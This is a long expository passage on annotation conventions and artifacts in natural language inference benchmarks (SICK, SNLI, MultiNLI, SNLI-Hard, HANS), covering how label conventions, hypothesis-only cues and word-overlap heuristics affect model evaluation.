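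A model trained on SICK can learn the patterns this procedure produces. One team in the 2014 competition that Marelli and colleagues ran found 86.4% of the contradictions by checking only for negative words. The winning system, four years before BERT, scored 84.6%, almost as high as BERT did after training on SICK. BERT trained on SNLI could not have learned that the opposite of a SICK sentence usually contains "not" or "no".

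BERT trained on SNLI also made mistakes that differences in convention don't explain. It labelled the pair "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" neutral, although the sentences contradict each other. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a photograph, so SNLI presumably contained few premises like that one.

### Whether both sentences describe one event

Marelli and colleagues defined a contradiction in SICK as a pair in which the second sentence is false whenever the first is true. SNLI had a rule that both sentences describe one photograph. SICK had no similar rule, so its annotators had no set way to decide whether "a man" in one sentence was the same man as in the other.

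The annotators didn't use either reading consistently. The SICK pairs below, which are shortened, have different labels although the relation in each row is much the same.

| Relation | Labelled neutral | Labelled contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions | A man folds a tortilla / a man unfolds a tortilla | A woman takes off a large cloak / a woman puts on a large cloak |
| Incompatible activities | Two dogs walk slowly / two dogs run quickly | The boy sits near the ocean / the boy wades through the ocean |
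| Same action, different person | A cowboy corners a barrel / a cowgirl corners a barrel | A blond child goes down a slide / a dark-haired child goes down a slide |

The tortilla pair comes from *NeuralLog* (2021), which notes that either label would be reasonable, depending on whether both sentences describe the same man. The other pairs are among the errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print. In the middle row, the word "the" might explain the difference, since "the boy" suggests one particular boy and "two dogs" could be any two. This can't explain the other rows, where every sentence begins with "a".

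This uncertainty produced logically impossible labels. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. Five people judged each SICK pair in one order and five in the other. In *Correcting Contradictions* (2017), Kalouli, Real and de Paiva found 611 pairs labelled as contradictions in only one direction. The other direction was labelled neutral in 603 pairs and entailment in eight.

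They attributed some of these to ungrammatical sentences or plain mistakes, but attributed 520 to the design of the corpus, mainly its indefinite articles and the lack of any rule about who the sentences referred to. One such pair has a fearful little boy on a climbing wall in one sentence and a fearful little boy on the ground in the other.

The simplest correction would have been to take the articles literally, but most of these pairs would then have become neutral. Bowman and colleagues had faced the same problem with their example of two boats. Changing "a" to "the" would have fixed the reference but also changed the corpus.

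Kalouli and colleagues instead assumed that both sentences described the same people and event, as long as each made a single statement and the two were close in meaning. Under this assumption, a sentence about a man getting into a car contradicts one about a man getting out of a car. They admitted that this was a compromise and that annotators could disagree about what counts as close, but it brings SICK nearer to SNLI's convention.

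### Relabelling the whole corpus

The 2022 project by Kalouli, Hu and colleagues extended the correction to all of SICK, which has 9,927 pairs in the version they used. Five logic-based programs first labelled the pairs. The researchers kept an original entailment or contradiction label if at least three programs agreed with it, and an original neutral label if all five did. They relabelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, which took two years.

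Each pair received a strict label, based on the exact meanings of the words, and a common-sense label where that differed. For example, cutting a tomato does not strictly entail slicing it, but most people would accept the inference. Under both kinds of label, the two sentences are generally taken to describe the same event when that is plausible.

Under the strict labels, 1,064 pairs changed label. About two thirds of these (699) went from neutral to contradiction, while only 34 went from contradiction to neutral and 241 went from entailment to neutral. Almost the same number of neutral pairs (713) became contradictions under the common-sense labels, so the change has little to do with how strictly one reads the words. Much of it probably comes from assuming that both sentences describe the same event.

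Talman and Chatzikyriakidis described SICK's notion of contradiction as closer to the logical one, yet Kalouli and colleagues' strict, logical labels contain many more contradictions than the original labels. The two groups differ only in what they mean by "logical". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had in mind a logic in which "a child" may be any child, while Kalouli and colleagues apply logic after deciding that both sentences are about the same child.

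The corrected labels can explain at most roughly 11 points of the gap between BERT trained on SNLI and BERT trained on SICK. Even if the SNLI-trained model gave the corrected label on all 1,064 pairs and was marked wrong each time, correcting them would raise its score only from 57% to 68%, still 17 points below the SICK-trained model.

The true effect of convention could be larger than that, because the relabelling was cautious. Kalouli and colleagues accepted 4,274 neutral labels without checking them by hand because programs agreed on them, but those programs default to neutral when they can't find a proof. They also kept "A woman is walking" and "A woman is dancing" neutral, since she could be doing both. An SNLI worker who had to write something false about a photograph of a woman walking could easily have written that she was dancing.

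People find these decisions difficult even when they have time to discuss them. According to *MonaLog* (2019), an earlier partial correction covered 3,016 pairs and changed 409 labels. When the MonaLog researchers labelled the 409 pairs themselves, they agreed with the correction on only 246. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues ran an annotation experiment on a small part of SICK and found several problems in the guidelines. The 3,138 pairs labelled by hand in the 2022 project had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.635 on the strict labels, near the bottom of the range for ordinary workers on SNLI.

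### Training on the new labels

Kalouli and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SICK with the old labels and with the corrected ones. The sentences are identical, so any change in a model's behaviour comes from the labels. The most direct check would have been to test an SNLI-trained model on the corrected labels, but they did not do this.

The test half contains 575 pairs whose strict label differs from the original. RoBERTa trained on the original labels gave the new label on 19.5% of them, and Kalouli and colleagues read such low scores as a sign that the pairs are inherently difficult. But a model that has learned the old labels ought to fail here. Its overall scores imply that it gave the old label on about 76% of these pairs, so it could predict most of them, and they can't have been mostly random slips. (Neutral is also SICK's commonest label, which makes it a good guess for a model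 that is unsure.)

After training on the strict labels, RoBERTa gave the new label on 57.2% of the disputed pairs, while BERT's share rose only from 20.1% to 29.4%. A few thousand examples seem to be enough to teach the stronger model part of a new convention. Both models remained far below the roughly 90% they reached on the undisputed pairs, so probably some of the disputed pairs are difficult or the new labels are still not entirely consistent.

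The new labels also changed how well RoBERTa transferred to the other corpora.

| RoBERTa trained on SICK with | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 52.2% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| Strict labels | 52.3% | 53.7% | 55.4% |
| Common-sense labels | 53.0% | 57.3% | 59.7% |

With the common-sense labels, RoBERTa gained about six points on the matched half of MultiNLI and seven on the mismatched half, without seeing any new text. This is good evidence that SICK's original labels were part of the obstacle to transfer. The gain on SNLI was under a point, which complicates the evidence because SNLI's one-photograph rule is the clearest case of the single-event assumption. BERT's scores on both corpora fell slightly with either set of new labels.

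Kalouli and colleagues suggest that SNLI was also difficult because it has many fragments without a main verb, such as "boy in field", while SICK contains only full sentences. The small size of SICK's training set must also account for some of the low scores.

### Recent reviews and prompted models

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) cites the transfer results as part of its argument that language models depend more on pattern recognition than on deeper reasoning. The losses between SNLI and MultiNLI fit that claim reasonably well. The SICK scores support it less, because a perfect reasoner who had learned SNLI's convention would also be marked wrong on the tortilla pair.

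Lappin also reports a 2024 experiment by Sadat and Caragea on sentence pairs from computer science papers. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 score of 77.2 and lost about two points when the subfield changed, close to what pretrained models lose between MultiNLI's genres. Llama-2, prompted with three solved examples, scored only 51.8. Experts scored 89.3 and non-experts 79.8. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current models, so its score is a poor guide to what prompting can do now. It also had only three examples from which to learn the corpus's convention, whereas RoBERTa had the whole training set.

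Prompted models can be inconsistent about contradiction even when it is clear what the sentences refer to. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested them on pairs of mathematical statements and checked whether the contradictions they identified held in both directions. About a tenth did not. SICK's annotators also marked some contradictions in only one direction, which may be partly because "a boy" might be a different boy each time. That explanation is hard to apply to a statement such as "Right adjoints preserve limits".

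A prompt can state the labelling convention, for example that both sentences describe one event. If convention is the problem, that instruction should change a capable model's answer on the tortilla pair but not its answer about typing. Work by Kalouli and colleagues suggests that written rules would settle only some cases. After discussing 345 practice pairs, they drew up guidelines for 15 kinds of problem, and the rules about shared events and ambiguous words worked fairly well. They could find no satisfactory rule for whether a big wave is a huge one, or whether a girl eating a cupcake is a woman, and gave up on assigning a single label to every pair.

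## Labels that can be guessed from the hypothesis alone

Most of SICK's sentences were generated by rule, and many of its problems came from how people labelled them. SNLI and MultiNLI have a weakness that comes from how workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers had to invent a true, a possible and a false hypothesis for premise after premise, and they fell into habits that often reveal the label.

A quick way to write a contradiction is to deny the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example "Nobody is in a pool", which contradicts a caption about a boy in a large pool, and found the phrase "nobody is" only in contradictions. Another way is to write that the person in the photograph is asleep, which rules out almost any activity a caption might describe.

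Workers tended to write entailed hypotheses by making the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, and an exact number to "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses needed something plausible that the premise didn't establish, and a purpose was easy to add. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that she was selling them "to help provide for her family". These additions made neutral hypotheses longer. Their median length in SNLI is nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

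Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of these cues. The instructions' example about two running dogs has "animals outdoors" in the entailment and "to catch a stick" in the neutral sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that language models given a similar writing task also leave cues in their hypotheses, so workers' haste probably doesn't fully explain the cues.

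### Finding the telltale words

To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. A word that is independent of the label has a PMI of zero.

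Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, give word counts for SNLI that serve for a worked example. "Sleeping" occurs 108 times, and 88% of those uses, or about 95, are in contradictions. With *N* observations in total, p(word, label) is 95/*N* and p(word) is 108/*N*, so *N* cancels. The labels are balanced, so p(label) is about 1/3. With natural logarithms,

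PMI(sleeping, contradiction) = log [ 95 / (108 × 1/3) ] = log 2.64 ≈ 0.97

"Sleeping" therefore occurs in contradictions about 2.6 times as often as it would by chance.

The formula gives any word found with only one label the maximum score of log 3, or 1.10, even if the word occurs only five times. To lower the scores of such rare words, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating. The last column below does the same with Poliak and colleagues' counts.

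| Word | Uses | Uses with its main label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | 95 (contradiction) | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Nobody | 52 | 52 (contradiction) | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| tall | 44 | 41 (neutral) | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| opposing | 5 | 5 (entailment) | 1.10 | 0.03 |

"Opposing" drops to almost nothing, as it should, because five uses could easily be a coincidence. Gururangan and colleagues used the whole training set, where the counts are much larger, so the adjustment matters only for rarer words.

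No single word predicts the labels of many hypotheses in a corpus. In MultiNLI, "because" is one of the best signs that a hypothesis is neutral, but it appears in only 4.1% of neutral hypotheses. A classifier therefore has to combine many weak cues.

### Testing without the premise

A hypothesis-only model measures how well all the cues in the hypotheses together predict the label. The experimenter deletes the premises, trains a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and tests it on new hypotheses. The classifier has no premise to infer from, so if it scores higher than always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline), the hypotheses themselves contain information about the labels.

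The idea seems to have started with a student, Leonid Keselman. In the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts credits Keselman with noticing in a 2016 course project that models given only the hypothesis do well. Three papers reported the result in 2018, one of them by Tsuchiya. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that looks at words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak and colleagues used a BiLSTM, and their MultiNLI scores are for the development sets.

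| Hypothesis-only model | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| BiLSTM (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

A model that guessed at random would get a third of the labels right, so the SNLI score of 67.0% in the first column overstates the share of examples that can be solved from cues, though Gururangan and colleagues more or less equate the two. Suppose that a fraction *c* of hypotheses reveal their label for certain and that the model guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/3, and a score of 67.0% implies that *c* is about half. For the matched half of MultiNLI, the same calculation gives about 31%. Real cues only make a label more or less likely, so these figures are rough, but they are a better guide than the raw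 scores.

Contradiction seems to be the easiest label to guess from the hypothesis alone. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 on contradiction, 0.62 on neutral and 0.58 on entailment.

Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only BiLSTM on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. On SICK, the model labelled everything neutral. This is consistent with the writing task being the source of the cues, although SICK is also a very small corpus to learn them from. The other datasets show that a hypothesis-only model can also learn patterns that aren't artifacts of how the hypotheses were written. For example, one dataset covers whether the participants in an event were sentient,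 and anyone can tell without a premise that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" is false.

A low hypothesis-only score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a different classifier might score higher. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got 61.7% on MultiNLI with T5, a large pretrained model, well above fastText's score on the same kind of text. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of only 21% to 29% for two language models given only the hypothesis, and takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But the experiment seems to have used ready-made models without training them on the dataset's hypotheses, so they would have had no chance to learn which words go with which labels.

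### SNLI-Hard

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labeled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had labeled incorrectly. The hard part of SNLI became known as SNLI-Hard. They tested three models that use both sentences, all from before BERT: the decomposable attention model, ESIM, and DIIN (the Densely Interactive Inference Network).

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI-Hard | Matched easy | Matched hard | Mismatched easy | Mismatched hard |
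|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% | 85.7% | 56.2% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% | 85.2% | 58.9% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

The models did 21 to 23 points worse on SNLI-Hard than on the easy items, and 22 to 30 points worse on the hard parts of MultiNLI. These gaps are the real evidence for Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely heavily on artifacts. They also noted that most of the models' success comes from easy items, but that doesn't show much, since two thirds of the SNLI test set is easy and even a perfect model would get two thirds of its correct answers there.

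I would be a mistake to read the whole gap as cheating, though.

A model that followed only fastText's cues would score zero on SNLI-Hard, but these models scored around 70%. In many of the hard items, the cue points to the wrong label, as when an entailed hypothesis contains "no", so even a slight reliance on cues lowers a model's score. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that filtering training data can create new artifacts. For example, removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a cue for the other two labels.

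Pretrained models narrowed the gap. After fine-tuning on several NLI corpora, RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the full SNLI test set and 84.7% on SNLI-Hard, a difference of about 8 points, compared with 14 for DIIN.

Some of the remaining gap between easy and hard items probably has nothing to do with learned cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, divided MultiNLI in the same way, using a simple hypothesis-only classifier that scored 54.3% (and 42% to 43% on ANLI). They prompted OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, without fine-tuning it, and it scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones. Part of this 6-point gap is likely due to hard items being more difficult or having more doubtful labels, although the model may also have picked up similar cues in pretraining.

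### Whether models that see both sentences use the cues

A hypothesis-only model never sees the premise, so its score shows that a cue to the label is available, but not whether a model trained on both sentences uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that happen to contain giveaways. Someone who never sees the premises has to use the giveaways, but someone who sees both sentences may still learn the task properly.

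They tested this by editing the premises of SNLI items whose label either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had predicted correctly. They left each hypothesis unchanged and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking an ox in a lush green field, and the new one puts her on its back in the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that uses only the hypothesis would still predict contradiction.

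RoBERTa trained on both sentences gave the new label about 73% of the time across 300 edited items, while a bag-of-words model did so 16% of the time. RoBERTa must have been using the premise, though its accuracy varied a good deal with the kind of edit.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
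| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The last row is the exception to Srikanth and Rudinger's remark that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Its hypotheses contain the kind of added detail that usually marks a neutral sentence, and RoBERTa often failed to accept them even when the new premise supported the detail. With 50 items per row, the standard error is about 7 points, so the shortfall is not due to chance. The cue seems to have overridden the premise, though the edits in that row may also have required subtler inferences.

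Elazar and colleagues got a less favourable result for MultiNLI. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. For example, the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might be paired with the premise "The dog barked". The correct label should then be neutral, and a manual check of 50 MultiNLI pairs found that it always was. A model that uses the premise should therefore change its answer, but twelve fine-tuned models did so in only 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, an older and smaller corpus with weaker hypothesis cues, the figure was at least 97%.

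Another possible explanation for the MultiNLI result is that the model has not learned to label unrelated sentences neutral. Workers wrote each MultiNLI hypothesis for a specific premise, so training includes very few unrelated pairs. "Contradiction" is also a defensible label for such a pair if one reads both sentences as describing the same event. Elazar and colleagues had to exclude SNLI for a similar reason, since a caption about one man often contradicts a random caption about another.

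Their experiment with GPT-3 fits this explanation. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer for 93% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs. With three examples of each label, it changed its answer for only about 62%. Nine examples are too few to teach many word cues, but they might well be enough to show that neutral sentences normally share the premise's topic. Elazar and colleagues mention a different possibility, that GPT-3 had memorised the benchmark.

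Training on swapped pairs labelled neutral raised T5's rate from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary MultiNLI accuracy at 89.3%. This fix is easy but may be superficial, because a model could learn to check whether the two sentences share a topic and still guess from the hypothesis whenever they do.

The most direct evidence on current models comes from new items without the usual cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two language models write hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences and told them to avoid habits such as using negation in contradictions. Volunteers then checked the labels. Eight other language models scored between 93% and 98% on the 148 items that remained. They can evidently draw these inferences without cues in the wording, although the items are easier than MultiNLI and only one person checked most of them. The same models still benefit from cues when an experimenter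 deletes words from the input.

### Cues that cross genres

Most of these habits come from the writing task, which was nearly the same for all ten MultiNLI genres. A worker can deny a sentence from a travel guide in the same way as one from a telephone call. Consistent with this, hypothesis-only scores differed little between the matched and mismatched halves. The BiLSTM lost 0.3 points on the mismatched half and fastText lost 1.6. RoBERTa, trained only on hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 62.0% on both.

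The small gap between the matched and mismatched scores therefore can't show whether a model has learned to infer or to rely on words like "never" and "because", since either kind of model would do about as well on unseen genres.

The hard items offer a partial check on whether shortcuts were hiding a loss of understanding on unfamiliar text. The shortcuts fail on these items, so such a loss should appear there, but none of the three models did clearly worse on unseen genres. ESIM scored 59.3% on the hard items from familiar genres and 58.9% on those from unseen ones, and the other two models did slightly better on the unseen genres. The standard error of each difference is about one point, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one.

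Testing on another corpus removes more of the cues. "Cat" signals a contradiction in SNLI because so many of its photographs show dogs, and "outdoors" is useful mainly for captions. Models may therefore lose some of their accuracy between SNLI and MultiNLI because such words no longer help them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) warns that a test set resembling the training data overestimates models that use artifacts, and uses other datasets as a check. However, negation marks contradictions in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model trained on one can still use that cue when tested on the other.

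A hypothesis-only model also cannot detect cues that depend on comparing the two sentences, such as whether every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise. In SNLI, this is true of 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the others.

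## HANS: do models mistake shared words for entailment?

In SNLI and MultiNLI, when every word of a hypothesis also appears in the premise, the pair is usually an entailment. A model could learn to predict entailment from the shared words alone, regardless of what the sentences mean. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues released in 2019, tests for this with 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments.

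HANS targets three heuristics. The last two columns of the table count the pairs in MultiNLI's training set that support or contradict each one.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair on which it fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
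| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, because a complete clause is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from the premise. The reverse doesn't hold, since "the actor danced" is an unbroken run in the second example but not a clause. There, "the actor" is the object of "near", and the doctor danced. The counts are nested in the same way, so the 2,158 pairs include the 1,274.

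### Why a model might learn these rules

The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on 89% of the MultiNLI training pairs to which it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one for every 17 pairs that support the heuristic. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

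The count depends on how one measures overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found 782 pairs with complete overlap and no entailment in part of the MultiNLI training set. Such pairs are still very rare in a training set of nearly 400,000.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they had to write something true. McCoy and colleagues expect the same imbalance in any corpus that crowd workers write, and SNLI has it too.

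The heuristic alone can't explain much of a model's MultiNLI score, though. In its strict form, it applies to only about 0.6% of the training pairs. If overlap also affects a model's answers on other pairs, the model must become more likely to predict entailment as more words match.

### How HANS is built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the hypothesis follows from the premise and five where it doesn't, then generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. One template pairs the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with a hypothesis that repeats the second noun and the verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". No pair written for one heuristic also fits a narrower heuristic, so a hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is never an unbroken run of words from its premise.

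HANS builds its sentences from templates, which give control over their content. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) had tested word order by swapping the subject and object of real SNLI captions. A swap can produce nonsense, such as a book reading a student, and a model could reject that hypothesis just because it is implausible. HANS avoids this by using nouns such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "senator", so its sentences usually stay plausible when the subject and object are swapped.

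HANS also controls for verbs that fit more than one sentence pattern. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples where "believe" takes a person as its object would have little basis for recognizing this. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each pattern a template needs.

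HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge but does not rule it out, so "The actor helped the judge" could be labeled neutral or contradiction. When a model trained on MultiNLI outputs neutral or contradiction, either answer counts as non-entailment. Merging the two labels before training instead of afterwards made little difference.

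Merging neutral and contradiction also avoids most of the problems with labelling conventions that affected SICK. Annotators may disagree about whether two sentences describe the same event, but that affects whether a pair is labelled neutral or contradiction, and both count as non-entailment in HANS.

### The results from 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: the decomposable attention model, ESIM, BERT Base and SPINN, which builds a representation of each sentence from its parse tree.

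| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
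| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

The last column averages the six HANS scores. Half the pairs are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50%. ESIM almost always gave that answer.

ESIM has access to word order, yet it did no better than the decomposable attention model, which ignores it. SPINN did somewhat better on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, perhaps because its parse trees mark which words form a unit. BERT did best on overlap, but its accuracy varied by template. It got 39% of the non-entailed pairs right in one template with "and", and none when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

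These scores are now out of date. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, reported 56.2% on the non-entailed half for RoBERTa-large. BERT's score also varies widely between training runs, from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019).

### Whether unfamiliar text explains the errors

HANS sentences don't resemble ordinary writing. They are short, and most are about professionals who see, advise or avoid one another. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) measured how much HANS differs from MultiNLI. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word, on MultiNLI and calculated its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text badly. Perplexity separated HANS from MultiNLI with a score of 98.3, which means that a random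 HANS pair would have higher perplexity than a random MultiNLI pair about 98% of the time.

Text can be almost that unfamiliar without causing such a collapse. When SNLI was the training corpus, MultiNLI's separation score was 96.7, but a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell by only 12.2 points from SNLI to MultiNLI. RoBERTa's confidence also barely distinguished HANS from MultiNLI, scoring 55.0, where 50 is chance. If the classifier had been guessing because the sentences were unfamiliar, its confidence should have dropped more.

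The better evidence is where the errors fall. Several HANS templates come in pairs that share a premise and differ only in the hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? | BERT's accuracy on the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators were helped by the managers | The managers helped the senators | Yes | 100% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | No | 0% |
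| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The judge saw the doctors | Yes | 100% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | No | 25% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The doctors saw the tourists | Yes | 77% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | No | 39% |

Unfamiliar vocabulary or style should hurt accuracy on both hypotheses about equally, because both use the same words. With the passive premise, BERT answered "entailment" every time, regardless of who had helped whom. HANS is also a change of genre, but that alone doesn't explain why almost all the errors fall on one label.

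### A general lean towards entailment

A model might also answer "entailment" to any pair that looks odd, whether or not the words match. HANS alone can't rule this out, because overlap is complete in every pair. Testing this explanation requires pairs with varying degrees of overlap.

Rajaee and colleagues did this with human-written sentences. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, then tested them on all of SNLI, with examples grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.

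| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The models' bias towards entailment reverses as word overlap falls. When the sentences shared few words, both models often missed entailments, such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". A fixed preference for one label can't explain both these misses and the false predictions of entailment at high overlap. The results also support the idea that the effect of overlap is gradual, though the bias towards entailment becomes severe only when the hypothesis contains no new words.

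Results on real captions also count against blaming HANS's artificial style for the low scores. Rajaee and colleagues' BERT scored 29.3% on the non-entailed half of HANS but only 13.3% on real SNLI captions with complete word overlap. RoBERTa scored 48.2% on HANS and 17.6% on the captions. The caption scores are probably too low, since a model is marked wrong when it correctly answers a mislabeled pair, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has noisy examples in its rare groups. But label noise would have to be very common to account for errors on more than four fifths of the pairs.

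Joshi and colleagues suggest instead that HANS may exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap. They selected MultiNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise, and BERT labelled 82.5% of the non-entailed ones correctly, compared with 12.9% on HANS. For RoBERTa-large the figures were 93.6% and 56.2%. They suggest that some of the loss on HANS comes from constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences that open with "probably".

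Joshi and colleagues' threshold weakens the comparison because it admits pairs with one or two new words, on which BERT performs quite differently. In the SNLI results above, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 83.0% just short of complete overlap and 13.3% at complete overlap. Non-entailed pairs with complete overlap must be a small part of the selection, since McCoy and colleagues' count implies about seven in every 10,000 MultiNLI pairs.

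Rare constructions probably matter for some templates, since BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed ones ranged from 0% to 50%. But they can't explain why BERT got no pairs like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" right, because those sentences use very simple English.

### Garden paths and human readers

Some HANS sentences are hard for people. In the garden-path sentence "The senators paid in the office danced", most readers first take "paid" as the main verb and have to start again at "danced". McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. The subsequence heuristic produces a similar mistake.

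Only three of the 15 non-entailed templates are garden paths, however, and all three are in the subsequence group. BERT averaged 12% over the 15 templates. Leaving out the garden paths raises its average to 14%, so they explain very little of its poor score.

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, who spent about nine seconds on each pair, scored 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same population on MultiNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%. The labels are therefore sound, but HANS requires more care than most people give to a task that pays two dollars.

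The workers labeled 75% of the entailed pairs correctly and 77% of the others. If they had been following word overlap, as the models seemed to, they would have done far better on the entailed pairs than on the others.

This balance is good evidence that few people judged entailment by word overlap, because the screening would have let through workers who did. McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 people who failed any of ten easy control questions and kept 95. Five of the controls paired a sentence with its own negation, which excluded anyone who always answered "entailment". A worker who followed word overlap would have answered these correctly, because the negated hypotheses contained "did not", which the premises lacked. The other five paired a sentence with itself, where the heuristic gives the right answer.

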